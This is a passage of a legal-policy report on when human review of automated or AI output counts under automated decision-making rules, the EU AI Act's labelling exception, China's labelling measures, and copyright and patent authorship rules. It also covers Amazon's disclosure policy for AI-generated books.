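The draft also treats some automatic results as human decisions because a person fixed the rule beforehand. If a shop chooses which payment cards to accept, the shop has decided to reject the others, even though a machine carries out the rejection. By the same reasoning, a lender that turns away everyone under 18 is applying a human rule. A minimum credit score is harder to classify. A person chose the threshold, but the program evaluates the applicant to produce the score, so the refusal looks more like a machine decision.

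The ICO's guidance is not yet final. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026 (ICO, 2026). In August, the law firm Edwin Coe still expected final guidance later in the year, followed by the statutory code of practice that the ICO has a duty to produce (*AI and Recruitment*). The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, which gives the regulator reason to want clearer rules.

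### California: a definition in three parts

California's privacy regulations give consumers the right to access information about automated decision-making technology and to opt out of its use. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. However, enforcement of the wider package will be phased in between 2027 and 2030, according to Baker Botts' *The CPPA Finalizes Rules on ADMT, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits* (2025).

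The regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses its output to decide without human involvement. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of that involvement. The reviewer must:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
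- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three parts are necessary. The clerk has the authority and may have the knowledge, but has not analysed the file, so the clerk does not meet the second part if the file contains anything relevant. A lender could reply that the program had already processed everything relevant, but that argument would be weak in most loan cases because the definition requires the person to analyse the information.

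The regulations are more lenient towards a clerk who does read the file. If the clerk analyses the score and the file but follows the score in 99 cases out of 100, the review appears to meet the definition, which contains no test of how much the score influenced the result. The agency's earlier *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* would have covered this case, because it also applied to output used as a "key factor" in a human decision, such as a score that a reviewer treats as a primary factor. The business group CalChamber (2025) objected, arguing that the opt-out should be limited to significant decisions made without human involvement. Faegre Drinker reports that the agency narrowed the definition in May 2025 after broad criticism.

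Organisations therefore have a strong incentive to add a reviewer. According to the National Law Review, a "human involvement" exception lets them avoid burdensome compliance work, but reviewers will probably be fairly senior because they need real authority. If so, substantive review would be expensive, and organisations would be tempted to give the title to someone junior and hope that nobody checks what they reviewed.

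The California result may make no practical difference to an actual lender, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers. Many consumer loan decisions would therefore fall outside these rules whatever the clerk did.

### New York City: how much the score counts

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies only to hiring and promotion. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The statute covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection later defined this phrase narrowly, so a tool is covered only if its simplified output, such as a score or ranking, is the only factor, counts for more than any other single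 factor, or is used to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

If the clerk worked in recruitment and rejected applicants in 20 seconds without opening their applications, this would meet the first of these conditions. The reviewer's power to disagree does not matter. But the law does not cover the tool if the recruiter says that the score counted no more than the applicant's experience, and outsiders have almost no way to check how much weight the recruiter gave the score.

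*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 published bias audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have concluded that their recruiters' involvement kept their tools outside the law's scope. Employers make that assessment themselves and need not publish it, so a missing audit reveals very little about whether they complied.

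The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), found weak checks on those assessments. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two about these tools in two years, perhaps because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool scored them.

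### Colorado: influence instead of replacement

Colorado's first AI law, signed in 2024, was due to take effect in February 2026, a date later postponed to 30 June. After a federal lawsuit, the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In May the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A pending challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

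The new act applies when a system "materially influences" a consequential decision, even if a person makes that decision. The system's output must be more than a trivial factor ("non-de minimis") and must affect the outcome, for instance as a score or recommendation. If the outcome is adverse, the organisation must explain the system's role, let the person correct their data and, where commercially reasonable, offer "meaningful human review". A human step at the start does not by itself remove these duties.

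How much it can help depends on what counts as a trivial factor. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) proposed two possible standards. Under both, material influence is presumed if the output concerns the individual, the decision-maker reviews it before or while deciding, and the outcome is consistent with it. The clerk's refusal meets all three conditions. The standards differ in how an organisation can rebut the presumption.

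Under the first standard, an output is a trivial factor only if its impact was trifling or incidental. An organisation could show, for example, that the decision-maker recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output, never viewed it, or followed a documented cut-off that decided the case regardless of the output. Under the second standard, the output only has to be less than a "substantial factor". The organisation could rebut the presumption by showing that someone with the necessary authority and understanding independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the outcome.

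The clerk who spends 20 seconds on a file fails both standards, unless a cut-off of the kind the first standard accepts decided the case. The choice of standard matters more when the reviewer is conscientious. Suppose the clerk sees the score, spends ten minutes reading the whole file and agrees with the refusal. The second standard would probably treat the score as trivial, so the applicant would lose the right to an explanation and a further review. Under the first standard, the lender would need persuasive evidence that the clerk judged the case independently of the score. Such evidence is difficult to produce afterwards, so a cautious lender would hide the score until the clerk had recorded a view.

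The act also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. It might therefore not cover a clerk who refused a loan after reading only a machine-written summary, even if the summary left out the facts most favourable to the applicant.

Colorado's statutory definition of the later review is unusually demanding. The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, have training and enough information to understand the output, and "not default to the system output". The draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) add that the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be neither the original decision-maker nor their subordinate. Automated decision-making technology must not assist the review, managers must not steer the result, and the organisation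 must keep timestamps, a list of the evidence available and written reasons specific to it.

One example in the same draft undercuts much of this. A shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card, and the customer requests a review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the credit score was below the threshold and confirms the refusal. Under the draft, the reviewer need not examine the underlying evidence. This is hard to reconcile with the statute's requirement to consider primary evidence, and lenders make many decisions of this kind. If the example stays in the final rules, which the attorney general must adopt before 1 January 2027, a reviewer could properly confirm many loan refusals without opening the file. The reviewer would still have to check that the system worked properly, which the 20-second clerk did not do.

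Lenders have more reason to follow Colorado's rules than California's. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) points out that Colorado's act covers data sets that California exempts. But only the attorney general can enforce the act, so a refused applicant who suspects a nominal review cannot sue under it. Until 2030, organisations will also generally get 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement, if a fix is possible.

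### The clerk under each definition

The table shows whether each rule's duties or restrictions on machine decisions would still apply after the clerk confirms the decision, first in the original example and then if the clerk reads the file properly before agreeing. It does not account for exemptions for financial data.

| Rule | 20 seconds, file unopened | File read, then agreement | What the text leaves open |
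|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Probably applies | Probably does not apply, unless the lender "draws strongly" on the score | How much influence the reviewer needs |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Probably applies | Probably does not apply | What "meaningful" requires, and whether data on the screen can stand in for the file |
| UK intelligence services test, on similar facts | Does not apply | Does not apply | Very little, since an opportunity to intervene is enough |
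| California | Applies if the file holds relevant information | Does not apply if the clerk can interpret the score | How thorough the analysis must be |
| New York City, if the clerk screened job applicants | Applies | Applies only if the score outweighs each other factor or overrules them | How anyone can establish the weight of a score |
| Colorado, first draft standard | Applies, unless a documented cut-off settled the case | Probably applies | What proves that a judgment was independent |
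| Colorado, second draft standard | Applies | Probably does not apply | How much other information is "substantial" |

The clerk's power to change the result is decisive only under the intelligence services test. Under the other tests, the review falls short mainly because the clerk never opened the file. None of the definitions sets a minimum time, so a review in which the clerk opened the file and skimmed it for the same 20 seconds would be much harder to classify in California and the UK.

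The 20 seconds would matter mainly as evidence, and only if someone recorded them. Colorado's draft requires timestamps for reviews that consumers request, but not for the clerk's original confirmation. The ICO's draft calls for a record of how the person was involved but doesn't specify what the record must contain, so a lender could try to comply by recording only the clerk's name and the word "confirmed".

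## When does human review remove the duty to label AI-generated text?

The AI Act's duty to label AI-generated text, in Article 50(4), has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers text that an organisation generates or alters with AI and publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. A text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation also holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. (Another exception covers uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime.)

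The act does not define review. Suppose a local news site has a language model write an article about the town's budget, and an editor glances at the headline and clicks "approve" after 20 seconds. On a literal reading of the act, the article has undergone "a process of human review". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, are much stricter and would require a label. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the CJEU can give an authoritative interpretation.

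### Texts, deepfakes and watermarks

The duty falls on the deployer, the person or organisation that uses the AI system under its own authority in a professional activity. At a newspaper, the deployer is the publishing company, and individual journalists are not separate deployers. A platform that only hosts text generated by others is not a deployer either.

The European Commission interprets "public interest" broadly, to include politics, public services, health, consumer safety and economic or cultural developments that people might debate. Unless the exception applies, the labelling duty therefore covers a machine-written summary of a newspaper's own article on a council decision, an AI-altered company report for investors and a storm warning that a weather service posts on social media. It does not cover fantasy novels, ordinary advertisements or a chatbot's news summary that only one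 user can see.

The review exception does not cover deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images, audio or video. Even if a broadcaster's editor examined a fake clip of a minister and took full responsibility for it, the broadcaster would still have to disclose that it was artificial. The duty also applies to artistic and satirical works, but with more freedom in how to disclose. One plausible reason for treating text differently is that a reviewer can check whether its claims are true, while a convincing deepfake may mislead viewers however carefully it was reviewed.

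Human review also does not affect a separate duty under Article 50(2), which requires the *provider* of an AI system to mark its output in a machine-readable way. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. In text, the mark is usually a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that a detector with the right key can recognise if the passage is long enough.

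An article can carry a watermark and lawfully have no visible label. Stan (2026) reports in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that Anthropic began watermarking the output of its model Claude on 2 August, and that the mark also appears when someone asks Claude to correct the grammar of their own writing. A detected watermark therefore shows that Claude may have processed a text, but not who wrote the first draft or whether an editor read the last one.

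### What the Commission counts as review

The Commission defines human review as the deliberate examination of a text's substance by one or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Reviewers must at least check the facts.

Editorial control is the alternative. A responsible editor must have the authority to approve, alter or reject the substance of the text, and must use it in practice. The editor's decisions must rest on substantive grounds, such as the accuracy of the information and the reliability of its sources.

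The European Commission then lists what does not qualify:

- superficial, formal or procedural checks, such as correcting spelling and grammar;
- the mere existence of an editorial policy;
- automated review;
- "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement".

The editor who approved the budget article after 20 seconds would fail on the last point. If the editor had compared the figures with the council's documents, found them correct and approved the article without changing a word, the exception would apply.

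The fact-checking requirement is more concrete than most guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR because it identifies something the reviewer has to do. However, the guidelines contain no rule about how much checking is enough, so it is unclear whether an editor who looks up one name in a 1,000-word article has met the requirement. A sensible reading would require more checking where an error could do more harm, but the Commission has not said this.

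It is also unclear whether editorial control exists when an editor-in-chief runs a newsroom closely and can reject any article, but reads only a fraction of what it publishes. The Commission excludes mere policies and cursory approval, which suggests that someone has to engage with each text. The act supports this reading because it requires "the AI-generated content" itself to have undergone the process. Still, a large publisher could argue that editors normally delegate control and spot-check articles, especially as the guidelines leave existing professional procedures in place.

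If AI modifies, supplements or reformulates a text after sign-off, the publisher must treat the result as AI-generated, and any substantive AI change voids the exception. If the editor checks the budget article properly and a program then shortens it for the site's mobile app, the short version would need a label or another review, because the program might have dropped a qualification or merged two figures.

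The second condition, editorial responsibility, is much easier to satisfy. It means ultimate legal responsibility for publication, which an individual, an editorial board or the publishing company can hold. A company that publishes a news site will usually have this responsibility whether or not anybody reads the articles before publication, so most disputes are likely to concern the human review.

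The Commission also wants the identity and contact details of the responsible person or organisation to be easy to find. The law itself does not appear to require this, according to *AI transparency in European news media* (2026), the Media and Journalism Research Center's description of a study of how newsrooms apply Article 50(4).

### What the examples settle

The European Commission gives examples of text that needs a label and text that does not. A website that posts AI-generated articles on EU policy without deliberate review must label them. A publisher must also label articles that a second AI system reviews and edits if a human editor then only checks the grammar. A self-published, AI-generated book on climate change also needs a label if neither a competent person nor the online shop selling it has reviewed it.

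The exception applies to a newspaper article under the editor-in-chief's control and to an academic blog whose posts go through internal peer review. It also applies to a sustainability report that compliance staff have reviewed, a translation that a person has reviewed, and a public safety warning that an official has approved before release.

The negative examples are easy to classify because almost nobody in them looked at the substance. Most of the positive examples name a role or a step without describing what the reviewer did. One official might check a flood warning against the latest river levels, while another might approve it without opening the forecast. Only the first official's review meets the general definition, but a public agency reading the example on its own might conclude that any approval is enough.

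### The Code of Practice requires a policy

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, final version, June 2026) is a voluntary code that helps organisations show that they comply. Commitment 4 covers the review exception and has separate terms for media companies and everybody else.

Media companies that are already subject to editorial standards and to regulation or self-regulation may rely on the exception by applying their existing review procedures. Other signatories must have a policy for human review or editorial control before publication. The policy must name whoever holds editorial responsibility and describe the organisational measures and staff devoted to adequate review. Signatories must publish contact details for the responsible person or function, but they do not have to document "individual instances of human review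 or editorial control".

The code fits awkwardly with the guidelines. The guidelines require somebody to examine the text, so an editorial policy alone does not earn the exception. Under the code, the policy is the main thing that a signatory outside the media has to produce. The two are formally consistent, since a policy can be necessary without being sufficient. But the European Commission says that authorities will concentrate on whether signatories have implemented the code's measures. An authority that finds a sound policy, a named person and a plausible list of staff may have little reason to check whether anyone examined the text.

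Organisations that do not sign the code have to demonstrate compliance in some other way. The Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the code's, and warns that authorities will probably want more detailed information from them. So a small website that has not signed could face more detailed questions about its reviews than a signatory whose editors approve everything unread.

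### How the record of each review disappeared

The first draft of the code, which the European Commission (2025) published in December 2025, was stricter. Under that draft, an organisation relying on the exception would have recorded the date of review and approval and kept a reference to the final approved version, such as a file name or web address.

The second draft, which the European Commission (2026) published in March, dropped both items. The law firm Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026) highlighted the removal of these logs. The aims of the redraft included more flexibility and a lower compliance burden, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* (2026). The June version went further and expressly ruled out a duty to document individual reviews.

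| | December 2025 draft | March 2026 draft | Final code, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement outside the media | Procedures and minimal documentation demonstrating review | Minimal documentation demonstrating review | A policy for review or editorial control |
| Person or organisation with editorial responsibility | Identified | Identified, with contact details public | Identified, with contact details public |
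| Date of review and approval | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Reference to the approved version | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Media companies | Same terms as others | May rely on existing processes | May rely on existing procedures |

The December records would not have shown whether a review was substantive, because an editor can approve an unread article and log the correct date. But an authority could have used them to check whether the article had changed after sign-off, which voids the exception under the guidelines. It could also have counted approvals per day. Four hundred articles approved by a single editor on one date would look much like Jeffrey Stephan's 400 foreclosure documents.

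The guidelines became stricter between the consultation draft and the final text, while the code became looser. The Commission added fact-checking as a minimum for human review, excluded automated review and introduced the rule on AI changes after sign-off. It also added assurances that media companies could rely on their existing editorial processes. Together, the final texts define human review more strictly but call for less paperwork to show that a review meets the definition.

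### The press-freedom argument and its limits

The Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists objected most clearly to the December draft in *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026). They argued that media law and press ethics already govern editorial control, and that requiring newspapers to document their procedures to use the exception would give public authorities an indirect way to supervise editorial decisions. They considered this an interference with press freedom, which both countries' constitutions protect. They wanted certain media outlets that are legally responsible for what they publish to be presumed to exercise editorial control.

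The worry about supervision is reasonable, because an official who can demand approval records on the grounds that an article might be AI-generated could use the same power to find out who handled an embarrassing story and when. This would be especially dangerous in a country whose government already pressures the press. The final code therefore states that Commitment 4 must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources.

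The proposed presumption is harder to defend. Article 50(4) requires both review and responsibility. If responsibility were enough to presume editorial control, an outlet could publish unread machine-written articles without labels until somebody proved that nobody had reviewed them. The final code does not go this far, because it requires media companies to *apply* their procedures. An outlet does not meet this requirement if its rules call for an editor to check every article but the editor checks none.

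EMMA and ENPA (2025), which represent European magazine and newspaper publishers, also wanted newsrooms to stay free to use AI if a person "duly" reviewed the final product under legal or editorial responsibility. They still called for clear labels on synthetic content. Their proposal is close to the eventual rule, although "duly", like "review", leaves open what counts as adequate checking.

Other groups pressed for changes to neighbouring parts of Article 50. Broadcasters argued in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) that the draft definition of a deepfake was too broad and would put labels on a lot of trusted material. The human rights organisation WITNESS, by contrast, used its *Input to the Second Draft of the First Code of Practice* (2026) to ask for mandatory data on the tools, models and operations behind a piece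 of content. Such data could show which AI system had produced a text, but not how carefully an editor had read it.

Readers had less say in these exchanges. *AI-generated journalism* (Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues, 2024) called for readers' interests to shape the transparency requirements. A good review may satisfy a reader who wants to know whether an article is accurate, but one who wants to know whether a machine wrote it gets no answer under the exception, however good the review.

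Media companies have another reason to claim that they review AI text. The European Media Freedom Act gives them some protection when large platforms want to suspend or restrict their content. According to Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum*, a company seeking this protection must declare, among other things, that it does not provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control. A publisher that admits its reviews were nominal could therefore lose this protection as well as have to label the text.

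### How could an authority prove that a review was cursory?

An authority would first have to establish that AI wrote or altered the text. Watermarks may eventually help, but Stan reported in mid-August that Anthropic had not released a detector. Under the code, providers may restrict detectors for ordinary text to verified expert users, because the results can be less reliable than for other content. Heavy paraphrasing can also remove the watermark.

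The authority would then need to know what the editor did. The Media and Journalism Research Center says that compliance depends on internal facts that nobody can establish from outside, so its study makes no allegations against particular outlets. The Center also avoids AI-detection tools because it considers them unreliable. A reader cannot tell whether an unlabelled article was written by a journalist, falls outside the rule or was thoroughly reviewed. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation has the right to complain, but this uncertainty makes the right hard to use.

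An investigator with access to the organisation would have more evidence, and the code's overview of staff could be useful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a website publishes 300 AI-written articles a day and has two editors who each spend eight hours reviewing them, which leaves just over three minutes per article. An editor could read a short article in that time but could hardly check the facts in most articles. The calculation would make a claim to have reviewed all 300 very hard to believe, though it would not show which articles had gone unchecked.

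Mistakes in the published text are another kind of evidence. If an article ends with a chatbot's offer to rewrite it in a friendlier tone, almost certainly nobody read it to the end. Invented quotations or reports suggest that nobody checked the sources, especially when they keep appearing. A single error proves much less, since careful editors also miss things. If an article was already accurate, a nominal review leaves no errors to find.

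Publishing software may also record when an editor opened and approved a draft. The authority could ask for these logs, but the code does not require an organisation to create or keep them. Without logs, the authority would have to rely on witnesses, as in the robo-signing cases. But questioning journalists about their work raises source-protection problems that did not arise with mortgage servicers.

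The outcome may depend on who bears the burden of proof, as it did in the Uber and AMAS cases. If publishers have to provide evidence of their reviews, a publisher that claims the exception without it would risk losing the exception. A cursory review will usually be enough in practice if authorities presume that a newsroom follows its own procedures. The guidelines lean towards requiring evidence from organisations outside the code, and towards something closer to a presumption of compliance for signatories.

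### Enforcement since August 2026

A violation can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin to me* explains that national market surveillance authorities have the main responsibility for enforcement, while the EU's AI Office has a narrower role. The relevant authority for most newspapers and company websites is therefore a national one.

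Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline to notify the European Commission of their single contact points. Only eight had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Publishers had no corresponding grace period. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* acknowledges that effective enforcement depends on member states designating authorities and giving them adequate resources.

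No authority appears to have announced a penalty for an unlabelled text by early December 2026. The first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules came in October and concerned incidents at AI labs, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Four months is short for an investigation, so the lack of penalties is weak evidence about how well publishers comply. 高 reports that the code's first list of signatories had more than 180 organisations, but AI providers can sign as well as publishers, and signing shows only what an organisation has promised.

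### California: messages that a clinician has read

California has had a similar exception in medicine since January 2025. Under Assembly Bill 3030, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write messages about a patient's clinical information must include a disclaimer and tell the patient how to reach a person. Neither duty applies if a licensed or certified human health care provider has "read and reviewed" the message. The law does not cover administrative messages, such as appointment reminders and bills.

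The word "read" excludes some nominal reviews that "review" alone might allow. A doctor who approves a batch of 50 unopened drafts has not read them, so the messages still need disclaimers. The licence requirement is also more definite than the EU's test of "relevant knowledge", although a licence does not guarantee knowledge of the particular condition or patient.

But California's statute does not define "read" or "reviewed", set a minimum time or require a record of the review. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a doctor can read an 80-word message in 20 seconds. If the message says that a test result is normal and the doctor has not opened the result, it is less clear that the doctor has also reviewed the message. The EU's fact-checking requirement would settle that case, while California's wording leaves it open. The difference matters because an experiment with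 simulated patient messages found that doctors can read a fluent draft and still miss a clinical error.

The patient also can't easily tell how carefully the doctor reviewed a message, because without a disclaimer it looks the same whether the doctor wrote it, checked it against the medical record or only skimmed it.

### New York and China: labels that survive review

As its sponsors presented it, the NY FAIR News Act, a bill before the New York legislature in early 2026, would require news organisations to label content that generative AI had substantially created and to have an employee with editorial control review it before publication. Review would be a separate duty and would not remove the label. A publisher therefore could not avoid labelling through a token review, though it might still use one to meet the review requirement with little effort.

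In China, the duty to label text depends on whether AI generated it. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, require visible labels in specified situations and hidden ones in the file's metadata. People who post AI-generated content online must declare it. The measures have no general exception for text that a person has reviewed, so the duty remains even after an editor has thoroughly checked and approved the text.

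A provider in China may supply content without a visible label if a user asks, but it must first set out the user's labelling responsibilities in an agreement, and it must keep records for at least six months. A user who publishes the content must still declare that it is AI-generated. To enforce this rule, an authority must establish whether AI generated the text, which can be difficult, but not how carefully anyone read it.

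## Can reviewing or editing machine output make it a human work?

US copyright depends on who created the words, so an editor who approves a machine-written article without changing it gains no copyright in it. The editor who approved the budget article after 20 seconds would have none, and neither would one who spent an hour checking every figure, although the hour-long check would remove the EU's labelling duty.

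### Why approval does not make someone an author

Copyright protects expression, such as the words of an article or the shapes and colours of a picture, but not the ideas behind it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) concluded that AI output is unprotected where a person had too little control over its expressive elements. Prompts alone do not give enough control, at least with the technology generally available at the time. People who use AI as an aid to their own creative work keep their copyright.

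The leading court case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, concerned a picture that the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register for copyright, naming his AI system, the "Creativity Machine", as the author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington, DC held that a work must have a human author to qualify for copyright. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026. Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Denies Cert in AI Authorship Case* (2026) points out that this leaves the ruling in place without the Supreme Court having addressed the question. *Thaler* does not establish how much a person has to contribute, because Thaler's application did not claim that he had contributed anything.

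*Allen v. Perlmutter*, in a federal court in Colorado, raises this question. Jason Allen used the image generator Midjourney to make a picture that won a state art competition. He says he entered prompts at least 624 times. Each time, Midjourney produced four images, and he could pick one and ask for variations. He then retouched an image he liked in Photoshop and enlarged it. The Copyright Office was willing to consider registering his edits but not the underlying Midjourney image. Allen refused to exclude that image from his claim, so the office rejected the application.

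The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) compares Allen to an art collector who gives a painter general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one. The collector does not become the author of the painting. The filing also cites a 1990 case in which a home builder gave a designer a thumbnail sketch of a floor plan and approved the finished drawings. The court held that the builder was not an author of those drawings.

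The office adds that the same prompt can produce very different pictures. The prompt "Celadon owl pitcher", for example, produced twelve pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. Allen could accept or reject a whole image but could not determine these details, much like a reviewer who can only approve or reject.

Allen replies that artists may adopt accidents as their own. He relies on a 1951 appeals court opinion about engravings, which suggested that an engraver whose hand slipped at a clap of thunder could claim copyright in the resulting variation. The Copyright Office answers that the slip was still the engraver's own mark, whereas Midjourney made nearly all of Allen's image.

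This is a good answer to the engraving case, but photography is harder to distinguish. A photographer who takes 600 pictures and keeps one can be its author, even though chance decided much of what the camera recorded. The office argues that photographers choose things like the pose, lighting and framing, and that their copyright does not extend to every element in the picture. The disagreement is partly about how much control is enough, and a judge could set a different threshold.

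A win for the government might not settle the matter for newer tools. The government said in its filing that the case does not concern models released since early 2025 that let users revise an image step by step in plain English. Someone who tells such a model to move a lamp and darken one wall has more control over the result than Allen had.

The law firm McBrayer expected the court to rule on *Allen v Perlmutter* in the second or third quarter of 2026. The case was still pending on 28 May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026), and the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter* listed no ruling at the end of August.

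### What editing adds

A person can gain copyright by changing machine output creatively or by selecting and arranging pieces of it. Kristina Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated the pictures with Midjourney. The Copyright Office accepted Kashtanova as the author of the text and of the arrangement of pictures and text, but not of the individual pictures. It said that substantive edits to a picture could count as human authorship, but considered one set of changes to a character's mouth too minor.

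Selection must also meet a threshold, and according to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, an arrangement of only two or three elements generally does not. Choosing one article from four machine-written drafts would therefore not make an editor an author, but arranging 40 machine-written poems creatively in an anthology might. The editor's copyright would cover only the selection and order, so anyone could still copy a single poem.

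ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Has the Copyright Office become more receptive to AI generated works* (2025) highlights a passage in the Copyright Office's January 2025 report about tools that regenerate only a chosen region of an image. These tools can give a person control over where individual elements go. On 30 January 2025, the day after the report came out, the office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, a picture assembled this way from AI-generated parts. It had first refused the application but reversed that decision after the applicant supplied a time-lapse video of the process.

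People can also contribute expression before the machine runs. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* describes *Rose Enigma*, an image that Kashtanova made by giving an AI system a hand-drawn illustration along with prompts. Copyright covers the parts of the drawing that remain perceptible in the output.

The machine's contribution stays unprotected after a human edits it. If an editor rewrites three paragraphs of a 20-paragraph machine-written article, copyright can cover the new expression in those three, and a competitor may copy the other 17. An editor who rewrites for style without checking any facts can gain more copyright protection than one who verifies everything and finds nothing to change, so a copyright claim is poor evidence of substantive review.

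### China: from generous recognition to proof of process

Chinese courts have been more willing to treat prompting as authorship. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for a man named Li, who had made a picture of a young woman with the image generator Stable Diffusion. A blogger had used it without permission. The court found that Li had made enough personal choices to count as the picture's author, by selecting and ordering prompts, setting parameters and adjusting them after seeing early results. It ordered the blogger to apologise and pay 500 yuan, about $70.

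Li's work was similar to Allen's, but the Beijing court saw repeated prompting as a series of creative choices, while the Copyright Office sees it as a sign that the user lacks control. The Beijing ruling does not support authorship by approval alone either, because the court relied on what Li did before and during generation.

Courts have since asked for evidence of those choices. A court in Zhangjiagang, Jiangsu province, rejected a designer's claim to pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. The designer had used fairly simple prompts, had no original records of the process and could not recreate the pictures. The Beijing Internet Court itself rejected a claim to a picture of a cat pendant, in a case it publicised in 2025. The claimant had no records from the time and offered a simulation made afterwards. The court wanted claimants to explain their creative thinking and to show what instructions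 they gave and how they selected and modified the results.

A claimant with better records won in Changshu, also in Jiangsu. The court there accepted copyright in a picture of a half-heart on the water after seeing how the claimant had revised the prompts and then edited the image in Photoshop. Chinese courts are not bound by one another's rulings as American courts often are, so these cases do not set a fixed national rule. But the courts put the burden of proof on the person claiming a human role, much as the Amsterdam appeal court did with Uber.

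### Patents: recognising a useful result

In patent law, the human contribution that matters is *conception*, the formation in an inventor's mind of a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention. Under the US Patent and Trademark Office's guidance of February 2024, a person who merely recognised and appreciated an AI system's output as an invention was not necessarily an inventor, particularly if the output's usefulness would be apparent to others in the field.

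The office withdrew that guidance in November 2025. The replacement treats AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment, and applies the ordinary test of conception. Mayer Brown notes that people may use AI to invent, but an AI system cannot be an inventor. The new guidance omits the earlier statement about mere recognition.

If a chemist asks a model for molecules that might block an enzyme and spots a promising one in the list, it is doubtful that the chemist conceived it, because the model supplied the structure. But a chemist who recognises an unexpected product in a test tube can be its inventor, and comparing the model to laboratory equipment makes it more attractive to treat the two cases alike. The present guidance leaves the question open. A chemist who modifies the molecule and works out how to use it has a stronger claim to be an inventor.

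### Amazon's line between "generated" and "assisted" books

Since September 2023, Amazon has required publishers using Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, to tell it about AI-generated text, images or translations when they upload a new book or republish an existing one. They do not have to tell Amazon about AI-assisted content.

Content is AI-generated if an AI tool created the actual text, image or translation, "even if you applied substantial edits afterwards". It is AI-assisted if a person created it and used AI to edit, refine or check it. Text is also AI-assisted if a person got ideas from AI but wrote it alone.

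| What the person does | US copyright | Amazon's category |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a machine-written book unread | None | AI-generated |
| Checks every fact and changes nothing | None | AI-generated |
| Creatively rewrites half of a machine-written book | Covers the person's new expression | AI-generated |
| Writes a book and has AI correct it | Covers the person's own expression | AI-assisted |
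| Gets ideas from AI and writes the book alone | Covers the text | AI-assisted |

Amazon's rule is stricter on human editors than copyright law is, because AI-generated content stays in that category however much they edit it. Publishers indicated on the upload form whether they had edited the AI content minimally or extensively, but either answer counted as a declaration of AI-generated content.

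This makes the order of work very important. A novelist who spends six months rewriting a machine's draft has to disclose it, while one who has a machine polish every sentence of a human draft does not, even though the two books could contain a similar mixture of human and machine wording. The rule is also hard to apply if the first novelist replaces every sentence. None of the words on the page would then come from an AI tool, and the novelist could argue that the draft was only a source of ideas. Amazon gives no percentage or other threshold.

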